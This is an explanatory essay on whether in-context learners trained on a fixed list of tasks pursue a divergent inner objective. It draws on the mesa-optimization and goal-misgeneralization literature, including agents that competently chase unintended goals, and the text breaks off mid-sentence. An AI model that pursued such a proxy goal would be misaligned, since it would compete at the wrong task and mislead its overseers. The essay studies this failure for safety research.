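# In-Context Learners on Unfamiliar Tasks: Do They Show a Divergent Inner Objective?

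## The experiments and the worry they bear on

In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model that receives "Hund → dog, Katze → cat, Vogel →" and continues with "bird" has worked out from two examples that the task is German-to-English translation. Language models acquire this ability through training on next-word prediction, without engineers programming a learning procedure into them. It is hard to tell whether a given task is new to a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore also study in-context learning in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they train from scratch on artificial problems. They choose which problems occur in training, so they can test the network on problems it has not seen.

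Such a network sometimes solves the unfamiliar problem and sometimes answers as if the problem were one from training. The second outcome resembles a failure that AI safety researchers described some years before the experiments began, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers never wanted. It also resembles what a competent statistician would do if they had good reason to believe that only the training problems could occur.

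### Regression from examples in the prompt

The simplest version of the experiment uses linear regression. The experimenter picks a hidden vector w, a list of D numbers, and then a series of inputs x1, x2 and so on, which are also lists of D numbers. Each input x has an output y = w·x, calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding the results. The prompt is the sequence (x1, y1, x2, y2, ..., xk), and the model has to supply the missing yk. Most versions add a little random noise, so that y = w·x + ε and the examples determine w only approximately.

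A task here is one vector w. All the examples in a prompt share it. During training the network makes a prediction at every input in the prompt, using only what came before, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the K positions:

L = average over prompts of (1/K) Σₖ (f(x1, y1, ..., xk) − yk)²

where f is the network's output. One prompt thus contains K exercises, from a guess with no examples at all to a guess with K − 1 of them.

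In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) drew a new 20-dimensional vector w for each training prompt, about 32 million in all, and added no noise. After 40 examples, their transformer's error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. The best match among the 32 million training vectors would have given an error of about 0.2, so the network cannot have been looking up stored vectors.

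With an unlimited supply of training tasks, though, no task really falls outside the training distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a list of M vectors once, from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and trained on that list alone. The finite list is the pretraining task distribution, and the normal distribution it was drawn from is the intended task distribution, the wider range of tasks that the experimenter wants the model to handle. In their standard case, w has 8 dimensions, a prompt holds up to 16 examples and the noise has variance 0.25. Their set-up has become a common test bed. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the same dimension and noise, and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses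 the same arrangement of training and novel tasks.

A new prompt can pose a familiar task. The experimenter draws new inputs and noise for each prompt, so almost no prompt occurs twice. If the list has 64 vectors, each appears in about two million different training prompts. A test with new inputs and one of those 64 vectors measures ordinary test error on a known task. A vector from outside the list poses a new task and makes the prompt out-of-distribution, meaning that its task, inputs or noise would never, or hardly ever, arise in training. Garg and colleagues, for instance, tested their network with unfamiliar noise, by adding noise to the outputs after training without it, and with unfamiliar inputs, by drawing queries from a different region of space than the examples.

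### Two yardsticks

Linear regression has the advantage that the best possible answer is a known formula, and in fact there are two of them, one for each task distribution. If w can be any vector from the normal distribution, the best estimate comes from ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X stacks the example inputs as rows, y lists the example outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, this would be the ordinary least squares estimate, the vector that fits the examples most closely. The extra term pulls the estimate toward zero, more strongly when the examples are few or noisy. The prediction for the query is ŵ·xk. Ridge regression doesn't use the training list, so it works equally well on tasks inside and outside that list and serves as the generalizing predictor.

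If only the M training vectors can occur, a different estimator is best. Its name is dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²)

For each training vector w⁽ⁱ⁾, dMMSE sums the squared errors on the examples in the prompt. The exponential turns that sum into a likelihood, so vectors with small errors get large weights and vectors with large errors get almost none. dMMSE then scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to average the training vectors. With no examples, the result is the plain average. As examples accumulate, one vector usually gets nearly all the weight. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) notes that in the limit of no noise, dMMSE picks the training vector with the smallest total squared error. dMMSE is the memorizing predictor. By a standard result of Bayesian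 statistics, no predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks, so a network that minimized its training loss perfectly would give the same answers.

A small case shows how ridge regression and dMMSE differ. Let the inputs be single numbers, let the noise variance be 0.25, and let the training list contain only w = 1 and w = −1. Suppose the true task is w = 1 and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.7, where noise has lowered y by 0.3. Ridge regression estimates w at 0.56. dMMSE estimates it at 0.99, because the only other candidate, −1, fits far worse. Knowing the list therefore helps on known tasks. Now suppose the true task is w = 3 and the example is x = 1, y = 3. Ridge regression estimates w at 2.4, and at 2.93 after ten such examples. dMMSE estimates it at 1.00 after one example and still 1.00 after ten. Both candidates fit badly, but dMMSE weights them only by how well they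 fit relative to each other. Since −1 fits worse, further examples only add weight to 1, which is also wrong. A network that behaved like this would treat a new task as one from its training list.

Ridge regression and dMMSE each take the same prompt as the network and return a number. The experimenter knows the noise variance and the list of training tasks, so they can compute all three answers at every position of every test prompt and measure the differences. Raventós and colleagues average the squared difference between the network's prediction and that of each formula. This is more informative than comparing losses, because two predictors can have the same average error and still be wrong on different prompts or in opposite directions. If the network's predictions are consistently close to one formula where the two disagree, the network computes nearly the same function as that formula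 on those prompts, whatever its internal method. When Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like dMMSE and did poorly on new tasks. Beyond a threshold in the number of tasks, its predictions moved toward ridge regression.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fold the two comparisons into one number. Write d(h, G) for the distance between the network's predictions and those of the generalizing predictor, d(h, M) for its distance from the memorizing predictor, and d(G, M) for the distance between the two. Their relative distance is

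½ (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M))

which is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. The measure has a blind spot. It presumes that the network lies somewhere on the line between the two, and a network that resembles neither, but is equally far from both, scores 0.5 just like an even blend. The case does occur: early in regression training a transformer may give the same answer to everything. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances as well, and anyone who wants to tell a competent wrong answer from a broken one needs them.

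### Classification from examples in the prompt

The second family of experiments replaces the numbers with labeled items. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with twenty drawings of each. A prompt has eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the model must supply. The loss is the cross-entropy on this last answer alone, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label.

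The rule that links inputs to outputs is now the assignment of labels to characters, which never changed in Chan and colleagues' training data. In many of the training prompts, which they call bursty, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. (A second character also appeared three times, to stop the network from simply giving the most common label.) The network could get such a prompt right by finding the matching character and copying its label, or by recalling the character's fixed label from its weights. Both methods give the same loss. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) deliberately keeps this ambiguity and adds a second training regime that reassigns the labels 0 and 1 at random in every prompt, so that only copying works.

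To separate the two routes after training, Chan and colleagues used two kinds of test prompt. The first contained four drawings each of two characters the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random. Recall can't help there, and a guess succeeds half the time. The second kept the labels from training but left the query's character out of the examples, so the network couldn't find the answer by copying and would guess correctly only about once in 1,600 tries. They also ran the first test on familiar characters with reassigned labels, so that the prompt contradicted what the network had learned in training. However, they scored only the probabilities for 0 and 1, so accuracy alone cannot reveal that the network has treated a new task as an old one. A network that strongly favored the character's old label, say 837, would get a poor or middling score,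 much like a network whose output made no sense.

Wurgaft and colleagues supply the missing reference predictors for a simplified version with random vectors as items and only two labels. Their generalizing predictor compares the query with each item in the prompt and averages the labels, giving most weight to the closest items. Their memorizing predictor compares the query with the items from training in the same way and ignores the examples in the prompt. "Answering as if the task were an old one" therefore means plain recall in this experiment, whereas in regression it means inference from evidence, because dMMSE uses every example in the prompt to choose among the tasks on its list.

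### An objective that agrees with the loss only in training

The experiments are of interest to AI safety because they bear on an older worry. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose for which someone selects a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is shaped to keep water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no such search. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, which cannot be determined from its behavior alone.

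Training is itself a search. It adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss, and the loss is what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the network that comes out contains a search of its own, the objective of that inner search is the mesa-objective, or inner objective. No programmer writes it down. Training scores the network's outputs and keeps whatever weights produce good ones, so the inner objective affects the selection only through the behavior it leads to. Hubinger and colleagues put this in two lines:

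θ* = the weights θ that maximize the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the behavior π that maximizes the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ)

In the second line the network with weights θ arrives at the behavior that is best by its own objective. In the first, training picks the weights whose behavior is best by the base objective, here the negative of the loss. O_mesa does not appear in the first line at all, and the expectation there covers only the training data. Two inner objectives that lead to the same behavior on those data get the same score, however far apart they would lead elsewhere. (The second line assumes that the inner search always finds the optimum, which a real network would not.)

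Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either, and if it competently heads for the red objects, they call it pseudo-aligned. A second example shows why more informative data may not solve the problem. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp and not on the button press itself. But an agent that aims to press buttons and one that aims to light lamps both press the button as often as they can, so a procedure that selects agents by their output cannot distinguish between them.

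These were thought experiments. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and acknowledged that one would be hard to recognize without a precise definition of "optimizer" or good tools for looking inside networks. In-context learning is still a natural place to look. A network with fixed weights whose predictions improve with every example must be running some learning procedure as it processes the prompt, and many learning procedures are optimizers. Raventós and colleagues cite the 2019 paper when they call in-context learning "potentially harmful" on the grounds that its algorithm emerges from training and nobody designed it.

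### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Because an inner search is so hard to demonstrate, later researchers defined the failure by behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, relative to teaching it the task from scratch. The tuning may be a better prompt or some training on a small amount of data. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

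Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. If the model lacks those capabilities in the new setting, the failure is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional. Their definition doesn't require inner search or an internal representation of a goal, so a misaligned mesa-optimizer is one special case of goal misgeneralization.

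Their main example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes between episodes, and it receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent often has a partner, a bot that visits the spheres in the right order, so following the partner is an excellent strategy. Shah and colleagues then replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and collecting penalties while avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before, even though it could have detected the problem from past rewards, which were among its observations. For contrast, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This capability failure was less harmful, because an agent that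 stands still or wanders at random ends up with a reward near zero, while the agent following the anti-expert did far worse than random.

The distinction also matters for the remedy. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with learned models of how the world works and what is rewarding. A better model of the world would probably reduce capability failures. But if the model of reward is biased, that improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong thing.

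Researchers can check which kind of failure such an agent shows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They counted those runs separately from the ones where the agent died or got stuck. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also defines the suspected goal as a second reward, not used in training, and checks whether an agent that scores badly on the true reward scores well on this one. A close match with dMMSE can provide similar evidence about an in-context learner. It shows that the network, while failing at the problem the experimenter cares about, almost perfectly solves another specific problem: predicting y on the assumption that w is on the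 training list.

The parallel is limited. Langosco and colleagues warn that capability failure and goal misgeneralization are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a network learns from inputs paired with correct outputs, as in the regression experiments. In a game, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward. A regression prompt has no environment to move through, and the network only outputs a number. If that number is right for w = 1 when the examples came from w = 3, the restriction to the training list might be part of the network's goal, or it might be an assumption about which tasks occur. Shah and colleagues' test suggests checking whether a little tuning makes the network's answers match ridge regression. But an easily tuned network could have had either a wrong assumption or a wrong goal. This leaves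 open whether an in-context learner that answers a new task as if it were an old one shows a capability failure, goal misgeneralization, or neither.

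## The view that the learner pursues an objective of its own

A network that answers a new task as if it were an old one can be read as a small case of what Hubinger and colleagues feared. On this reading, the network contains an optimizer whose objective worked well on the training tasks, and the network keeps pursuing that objective on a new task. It is hard to find anyone who argues this outright for networks trained on regression or classification prompts, so the argument has to be assembled from research done for other purposes.

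*What is inner alignment?*, an essay about reinforcement learning agents that adapt to new problems at test time, comes closest to stating the view. In its toy example, an agent chooses among options that show it a vector of observations o instead of a payoff. During training the hidden reward is a fixed function f(o), so the agent does well only if it learns an approximation of f. If the observations at test time come from a different distribution, the approximation may be poor, and the agent then competently picks options that score well under its approximation but badly under f. The essay adds that a language model fine-tuned to follow prompts with worked examples might similarly misunderstand the goal of an unfamiliar prompt and plan for the wrong one.

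A regression learner has no reward to approximate and no plan to make, so the example doesn't carry over directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) connects the two literatures more loosely. It describes the inner alignment problem of getting a learned optimizer's objective to match the base objective, then cites papers on in-context learning by gradient descent as developments of the same hypothesis. But evidence that a transformer optimizes doesn't show that it optimizes for the wrong objective, and the view requires both.

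### Gradient descent in an attention layer

The evidence for optimization is strongest in very small networks. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt, computes a query, a key and a value at each position. Its output at the current position is a weighted sum of the values at that position and all earlier ones. The weight on each value depends on the inner product of the key at the same position with the current query. Standard transformers apply softmax to these products, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. Linear attention uses the products themselves as the weights.

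Now suppose someone fits a vector w to the examples in a regression prompt by gradient descent on the squared error ½ Σⱼ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)², starting from w = 0. The gradient there is −Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, so one step of size η gives

w = η Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

and the prediction for the query input is

w·xk = η Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·xk)

A linear attention layer that uses xⱼ as the key, xk as the query and ηyⱼ as the value outputs exactly this sum. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and η = 0.2, both calculations give 12 for the input 4, which is correct for w = 3. The layer adds up the example outputs, each weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input and the new input, without ever storing w.

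This construction, which von Oswald and colleagues published in 2022, shows only that suitable weights exist. They also trained a single linear layer on regression prompts and compared it with one gradient step. Even a skeptical forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, grants that the match was complete. The layer had trained on prompts with ten examples, but its error equaled that of the gradient step on prompts with five to fifty. The two also responded the same way to small changes in the input, which is better evidence of a shared method than equal error is.

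Those networks had trained on regression prompts, so training forced them to learn in context. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed that requirement and trained networks only to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case each element is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random W, so the network cannot memorize it and has to estimate it from the sequence so far. The proposed inner objective after t elements is

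L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over i from 1 to t − 1

where Φ is the running estimate of W. Single linear layers again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper networks with softmax attention, the first layer copies each element next to its successor, which turns the sequence into a set of input–output pairs, and the later layers improve the fit to those pairs. The error of a seven-layer network fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an improved form of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, without regard to how the network behaved.

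### What training provably finds

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training can reach the gradient-step solution. They analyze one linear attention layer and noiseless sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W rotates each coordinate in the complex plane without changing its size. Their condition is that certain averages of products of the coordinates of the starting point x₁ are zero and some of its higher moments are finite. Independent coordinates drawn from one mean-zero distribution with finite moments, such as a normal distribution, satisfy it. If the weights also start from a particular diagonal form, training by infinitely small steps converges to a layer that takes one gradient step from W = 0 on squared error. The condition keeps the gradients of all the weights at zero except for two scale factors, whose product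 sets the step size.

The result depends on the data. When Zheng and colleagues fixed the starting point at a vector of ones, which violates the condition, they proved that the layer generally does not learn plain gradient descent.

Even where the layer does learn it, its predictions can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues show that, given long sequences, the layer recovers the true process only if the starting points meet a stricter condition, which normally distributed starting points fail. For those, the prediction is on average one fifth of the true value, however long the prompt. It falls short because the layer has a single step size for all sequences, while the right step size for a coordinate is inversely proportional to its squared size, which varies from sequence to sequence. Minimizing squared error leads to a step size that suits the largest values. Starting points with one nonzero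 coordinate, always c or −c, meet the stricter condition because the same step size is right every time.

The layer reduces the right quantity but with too little computation, and it falls short even on its own training distribution, so this result should not be read as a divergent objective. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues do better with more layers. The proof does give the view some support, because it shows that the training data determine details of the inner procedure, which then stay the same when the data change. For instance, if the starting values at test time were three times as large, the formula in the proof implies that the average prediction would rise from one fifth of the true value to nine fifths.

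### Whether the label fits

The 2022 paper set off an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. A summary there, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, records the main positions. The commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, thought it vacuous to call such a system an optimizer. The trained layer computes one fixed formula, which happens to equal a gradient step on squared error. It can't compute gradients in general, and it can't switch to a different objective, such as absolute error, unless its weights change. nostalgebraist argued that if an optimizer needn't be able to adapt to a new objective, then any program is one, because one can always pick a function that its behavior maximizes.

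For a single layer this seems right. The sum η Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ·xk) contains no squared error, and the 2019 definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents. Deeper networks come closer to meeting this requirement, since the 2022 construction tracks the remaining error on each example and reduces it layer by layer. A transformer is also not always tied to one objective. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports work by Bai and colleagues in which a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms for regression and for classification, depending on the prompt. This work shows that weights with this ability exist, but leaves open whether ordinary training finds them.

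Other commenters accepted the label but doubted that it mattered. Arguments that a misaligned optimizer would seek power or deceive its trainers concern systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs. These transformers evaluate only how well an internal model fits the numbers in the prompt, so any divergent objective in a regression learner would be a divergent standard of fit, which is much less dangerous than the agents in the 2019 paper. The result undermines one reason for dismissing the worry, that an internal optimizer is too inefficient for a network to learn, but it provides no evidence that training favors optimizers whose objectives concern outcomes in the world.

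### Whether the evidence extends beyond the smallest networks

*No convincing evidence* criticizes the experiments themselves. With two or more layers, the 2022 networks no longer matched plain gradient descent but a variant called GD++, which first transforms the inputs and has an additional parameter to tune. The post raises the suspicion that GD++ came from a search for an algorithm that would fit, though a commenter replied that it closely resembles the known dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression. With softmax attention, the match was imperfect. The post also calls the one-layer result unsurprising because a linear layer is just a single matrix multiplication. This argument goes too far because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the output of linear attention is not linear in the prompt. The sum above multiplies three of the prompt's entries together.

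The more serious objection in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* is that language models learn in context as a by-product of predicting text, whereas the 2022 networks trained only on regression prompts. A language model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so a prompt about capital cities serves largely to show it which question it is answering. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make the same objection to experiments that train a model explicitly for in-context learning. The post is harsher still on a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which claimed that GPT models perform gradient descent on their activations. It argues that most of the similarities the paper listed between in-context learning and fine-tuning followed from how the paper set up the comparison.

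The 2023 experiments answer part of this. The resemblance to gradient descent survived when nobody trained the network specifically on regression, a question the post had left open. Von Oswald and colleagues also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones and found that, for inputs with enough dimensions, every replacement after the first layer behaved nearly the same as the original. For the full networks, however, they rely on matching error curves and on probes, which are simple linear readouts trained on a network's activations. Two different algorithms can have the same error curve, and in almost any network the later layers predict the answer better than the early ones. Probes could also recover the inputs in a rescaled form that the proposed algorithm needs as an intermediate step, which is more specific evidence.

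*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* finds "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by mesa-optimization, but considers it unclear whether language models learn to do this from training on text. It notes that even for linear regression, researchers disagree about whether the learned algorithm is gradient descent or a faster method such as Newton's. That disagreement matters little for the view that the learner pursues an objective of its own, because both methods minimize the same error.

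### How the inner objective could diverge

The second half of the case is that training selects networks only by their outputs on the training data, so it could favor an objective other than the intended one. When a network is trained on regression tasks whose vectors all come from a fixed list, its objective could be to find the vector that best fits the examples, as intended, or the vector *on the list* that best fits them. In the maze with red doors, the intended and unintended goals earned equal reward, but here the restricted objective does better because using the list lowers the error on training tasks. A network with enough capacity and training should therefore end up with the restricted objective, which fails on new tasks.

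Von Oswald and colleagues came across a milder example when they gave regression prompts to networks trained on sequences in which each element determines the next. These networks pair each element with its successor, so a prompt of the form x1, y1, x2, y2 produces the correct pairs (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) but also the spurious pair (y1, x2). A prompt with n examples produces n − 1 spurious pairs. The networks fit all the pairs, correct and spurious, and their error rose briefly with the first examples before it fell. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same pairs showed the same rise. Tuning a single separator token to mark the boundaries between examples improved the results considerably, so by Shah and colleagues' test the networks had much of the capability the task required.

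This is a competent error carried over from training. It is less clear that it reveals a divergent objective, because the networks still minimized squared error and were wrong about which numbers belonged together. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as Bayesian inference that is correct for the training sequences. The case as a whole also has a gap, because the networks in which researchers have identified gradient descent were trained on an unlimited supply of tasks, where the inner objective is the one an experimenter would have chosen. Training on a fixed list of tasks creates the incentive for a divergent objective, but these demonstrations of an inner optimizer do not come from networks trained that way.

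### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a network's errors on an unfamiliar prompt should be competent. The network should still use the examples, and its answers should settle as more arrive, even if they settle on the wrong value, as dMMSE settles on 1 when the true w is 3. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers whose regression performance collapses abruptly under a moderate shift. It attributes the collapse to the architecture, because attention can concentrate on a small part of the prompt when the network needs the rest. Such failures would count against the view, since a network that has stopped using its examples is not competently fitting them to anything.

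The errors should also be systematic and point toward what scored well in training. Regularity alone is too weak a test, because the layer that Zheng and colleagues analyze would overshoot tripled starting values in a perfectly regular way without any rival goal. The experimenter should be able to name the suspected objective from the training data and calculate the wrong answers in advance. For example, two networks trained on different lists of tasks should give different wrong answers to the same prompt, each in line with its own list. A statistician who believed that only the listed tasks could occur would make the same errors, so testing this prediction can more easily refute the view than establish it.

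Finally, if this view is right, further training on the same tasks should not remove the errors. The loss does not penalize what the network does on tasks outside the list, and where the restricted objective has the lower loss, more training should entrench it. *What is inner alignment?* does recommend training on the new tasks as a remedy, provided that the designers have a reward they can trust there. But if a network's errors on new tasks faded while it continued to train only on the old ones, the view could not readily explain the improvement.

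## The view that the learner infers correctly from the tasks it was trained on

A network can make competent, systematic and predictable errors on new tasks without having any objective besides low error. On this view, the network's objective and its inference from the examples are both sound, and it errs because its training gave the new task no weight.

*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) describes an ideal case in which a model has unlimited data and compute. Such a model would learn the distribution that produced its training prompts, because doing so gives the lowest loss, and would answer each new prompt by conditioning on the examples in it. In Bayesian terms, the pretraining task distribution is the prior, which gives the probability of each task before the model sees any examples. Conditioning on the examples updates the prior to the posterior,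 which gives the probability of each task given those examples.

### Why the best predictor is a posterior mean

At position k in the prompt, let S be everything the network sees, which is the earlier examples and the input xk. The expected loss at this position is the average of (f(S) − yk)² over the training distribution. It helps to average first over the possible values of yk given S, and then over S.

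For a fixed S the network outputs a single number, a. Let m = E[yk | S] be the average of yk given S. Then

E[(a − yk)² | S] = (a − m)² + E[(m − yk)² | S]

The cross term, 2(a − m)·E[m − yk | S], is zero because m is the average of yk. The last term does not depend on a, so the loss is smallest when a = m. A network flexible enough to answer each prompt separately can reach this minimum for every S at once, and any other answer adds (a − m)² to the loss.

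It remains to find m. Since yk = w·xk + ε and the new noise averages zero whatever came before, m = ŵ·xk, where ŵ is the average of w given the examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the examples is proportional to p(w), its probability in training, times the likelihood of the examples under w. Therefore

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, w) dw / ∫ p(w) ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, w) dw

which is the posterior mean. Raventós and colleagues derive both of their yardsticks from this formula. If p(w) gives equal weight to the M training vectors and none to any other, the integrals become sums and the result is dMMSE. If p(w) is the standard normal distribution, the posterior is also normal and its mean is the ridge regression estimate.

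The prior enters the formula only because training averages the loss over training prompts. The derivation does not include the tasks the experimenter hoped the network would solve.

### Tasks with no prior weight

The formula multiplies the likelihood of each task by p(w). If p(w) is zero, the product is zero however well the task fits, and it stays zero after any number of examples. (For a continuous distribution p(w) is a density, and the argument applies to regions where the density is zero.) The logarithm of the odds between two tasks a and b shows the same thing:

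log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σⱼ log [p(yⱼ | xⱼ, a) / p(yⱼ | xⱼ, b)]

Each example adds a finite amount of evidence, so a task with a small prior probability can become probable if the prompt is long enough. But if a task's prior probability is zero, its log prior is minus infinity, and no finite number of examples can make the task probable.

Suppose again that the training list contains only w = 1 and w = −1 and the noise variance is 0.25, but the true task is w = 0.5 and every example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Candidate 1 is off by 0.5 on each output, and candidate −1 is off by 1.5. Dividing the squared errors by 2σ² = 0.5 gives penalties of 0.5 and 4.5, so one example gives log-odds of 4 in favor of 1, or about 55 to 1. The posterior probabilities are then 0.982 and 0.018, and dMMSE estimates w at 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, while ridge regression estimates it at 0.5/1.25 = 0.400.

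After four such examples, the log-odds are 16, or almost nine million to one. The dMMSE estimate is about 1.000, and the ridge regression estimate is 2/4.25 = 0.471. The additional examples moved ridge regression closer to the truth but increased the weight dMMSE puts on a wrong task. All four outputs were 0.5 lower than w = 1 implies, but with only two candidate tasks, the only remaining explanation is that the noise was negative four times in a row.

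With more tasks on the list, the posterior concentrates on the listed vector closest to the true vector w\* as examples accumulate. This is because, for inputs from a standard normal distribution, a listed vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ has an expected squared error of σ² + ‖w⁽ⁱ⁾ − w\*‖² on each example, which is smallest for the closest vector. More examples do not remove the error due to that vector's distance from w\*.

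The derivation determines the best answer only for prompts that the training tasks could produce. In the two-task example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If all inputs are 1 and w = 1, four outputs average 0.5 or less in about one prompt in 44, and sixteen outputs average that low in about one in 32,000. A training run of 128 million prompts, half of them from w = 1, would include about two thousand of these sixteen-example prompts, so the loss still pushes the network toward the answer 1 on them. If the true w were 3, however, sixteen examples would be unlike anything that either training task generates. The formula still gives an answer for such a prompt, but the loss was never computed on one during training. The view can then predict only that the network continues as it did on more ordinary prompts.

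### Evidence that networks follow their training distribution

The match with dMMSE that Raventós and colleagues found in networks trained on few tasks is what the view predicts. Panwar and colleagues tested it on richer distributions. In one experiment w had ten components. The first was 3 in half of the training tasks and −3 in the other half, and the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution. The exact posterior mean is then a blend,

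ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + β₂ŷ₂

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the best predictions for the two families of tasks, and β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of those families. The network's error nearly coincided with that of the blend at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the vector that the network was implicitly using, by asking for its predictions on twenty inputs after the same examples and solving the resulting equations. That vector matched the blend too. They conclude that the network need not first identify the type of task and then solve it, because a single calculation does both.

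For comparison, they computed the answers of a predictor that assumed the wrong family. Its error kept rising as they added examples. This predictor gives no weight to the true value of the first component, so it has to compensate by distorting its estimates of the other nine.

A second experiment tested which functions a network favors when several fit the examples equally well. Each function was a sum of sine and cosine waves. Panwar and colleagues trained one network on functions containing all frequencies from 1 to 10. After two examples, its implied function gave every frequency about the same weight. They trained another network on a mixture of ten families, where the first family contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. Low frequencies were therefore more common in training, and with few examples this network favored them. When the training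 data was shifted toward high frequencies, the preference reversed. A fixed preference for simple functions would not have reversed, so this is good evidence that the preference came from the data.

These two experiments tested the networks on new functions from families used in training. They support the claim that the training distribution acts as a prior when the examples don't determine the answer, but they don't test how the networks handle a task that has zero weight in that prior.

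The view is also consistent with the gradient descent that researchers found in small networks. Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to the posterior mean that a network with few layers can compute. For linear regression, gradient steps converge on the best fit as successive layers repeat them. If Panwar and colleagues are right, an internal optimizer and correct Bayesian inference describe the same network at different levels, and finding an internal optimizer would not be evidence against correct inference.

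### Rare tasks and heavy tails

Between tasks that are common in training and tasks that never occur lie those that are merely rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the error on them in two ways. The simpler bound applies to any predictor, Bayesian or not. Let R(w) be its average error on prompts from task w, let p(w) be the density of tasks in training and q(w) their density at test time. Then

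test error = ∫ q(w) R(w) dw = ∫ [q(w)/p(w)] p(w) R(w) dw ≤ max [q(w)/p(w)] × ∫ p(w) R(w) dw

The last integral is the in-distribution error, which is the error on fresh tasks from the training distribution. So the out-of-distribution error is at most the in-distribution error times the largest density ratio between test and training tasks. If one kind of task makes up 1% of training and 50% of the test, the ratio is 50, and the error can be at most 50 times as high. If that kind of task never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the error.

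The other bound is about the posterior itself. Azizian and Hasan show that the expected divergence between the inferred task and the true task w\* is at most a constant times

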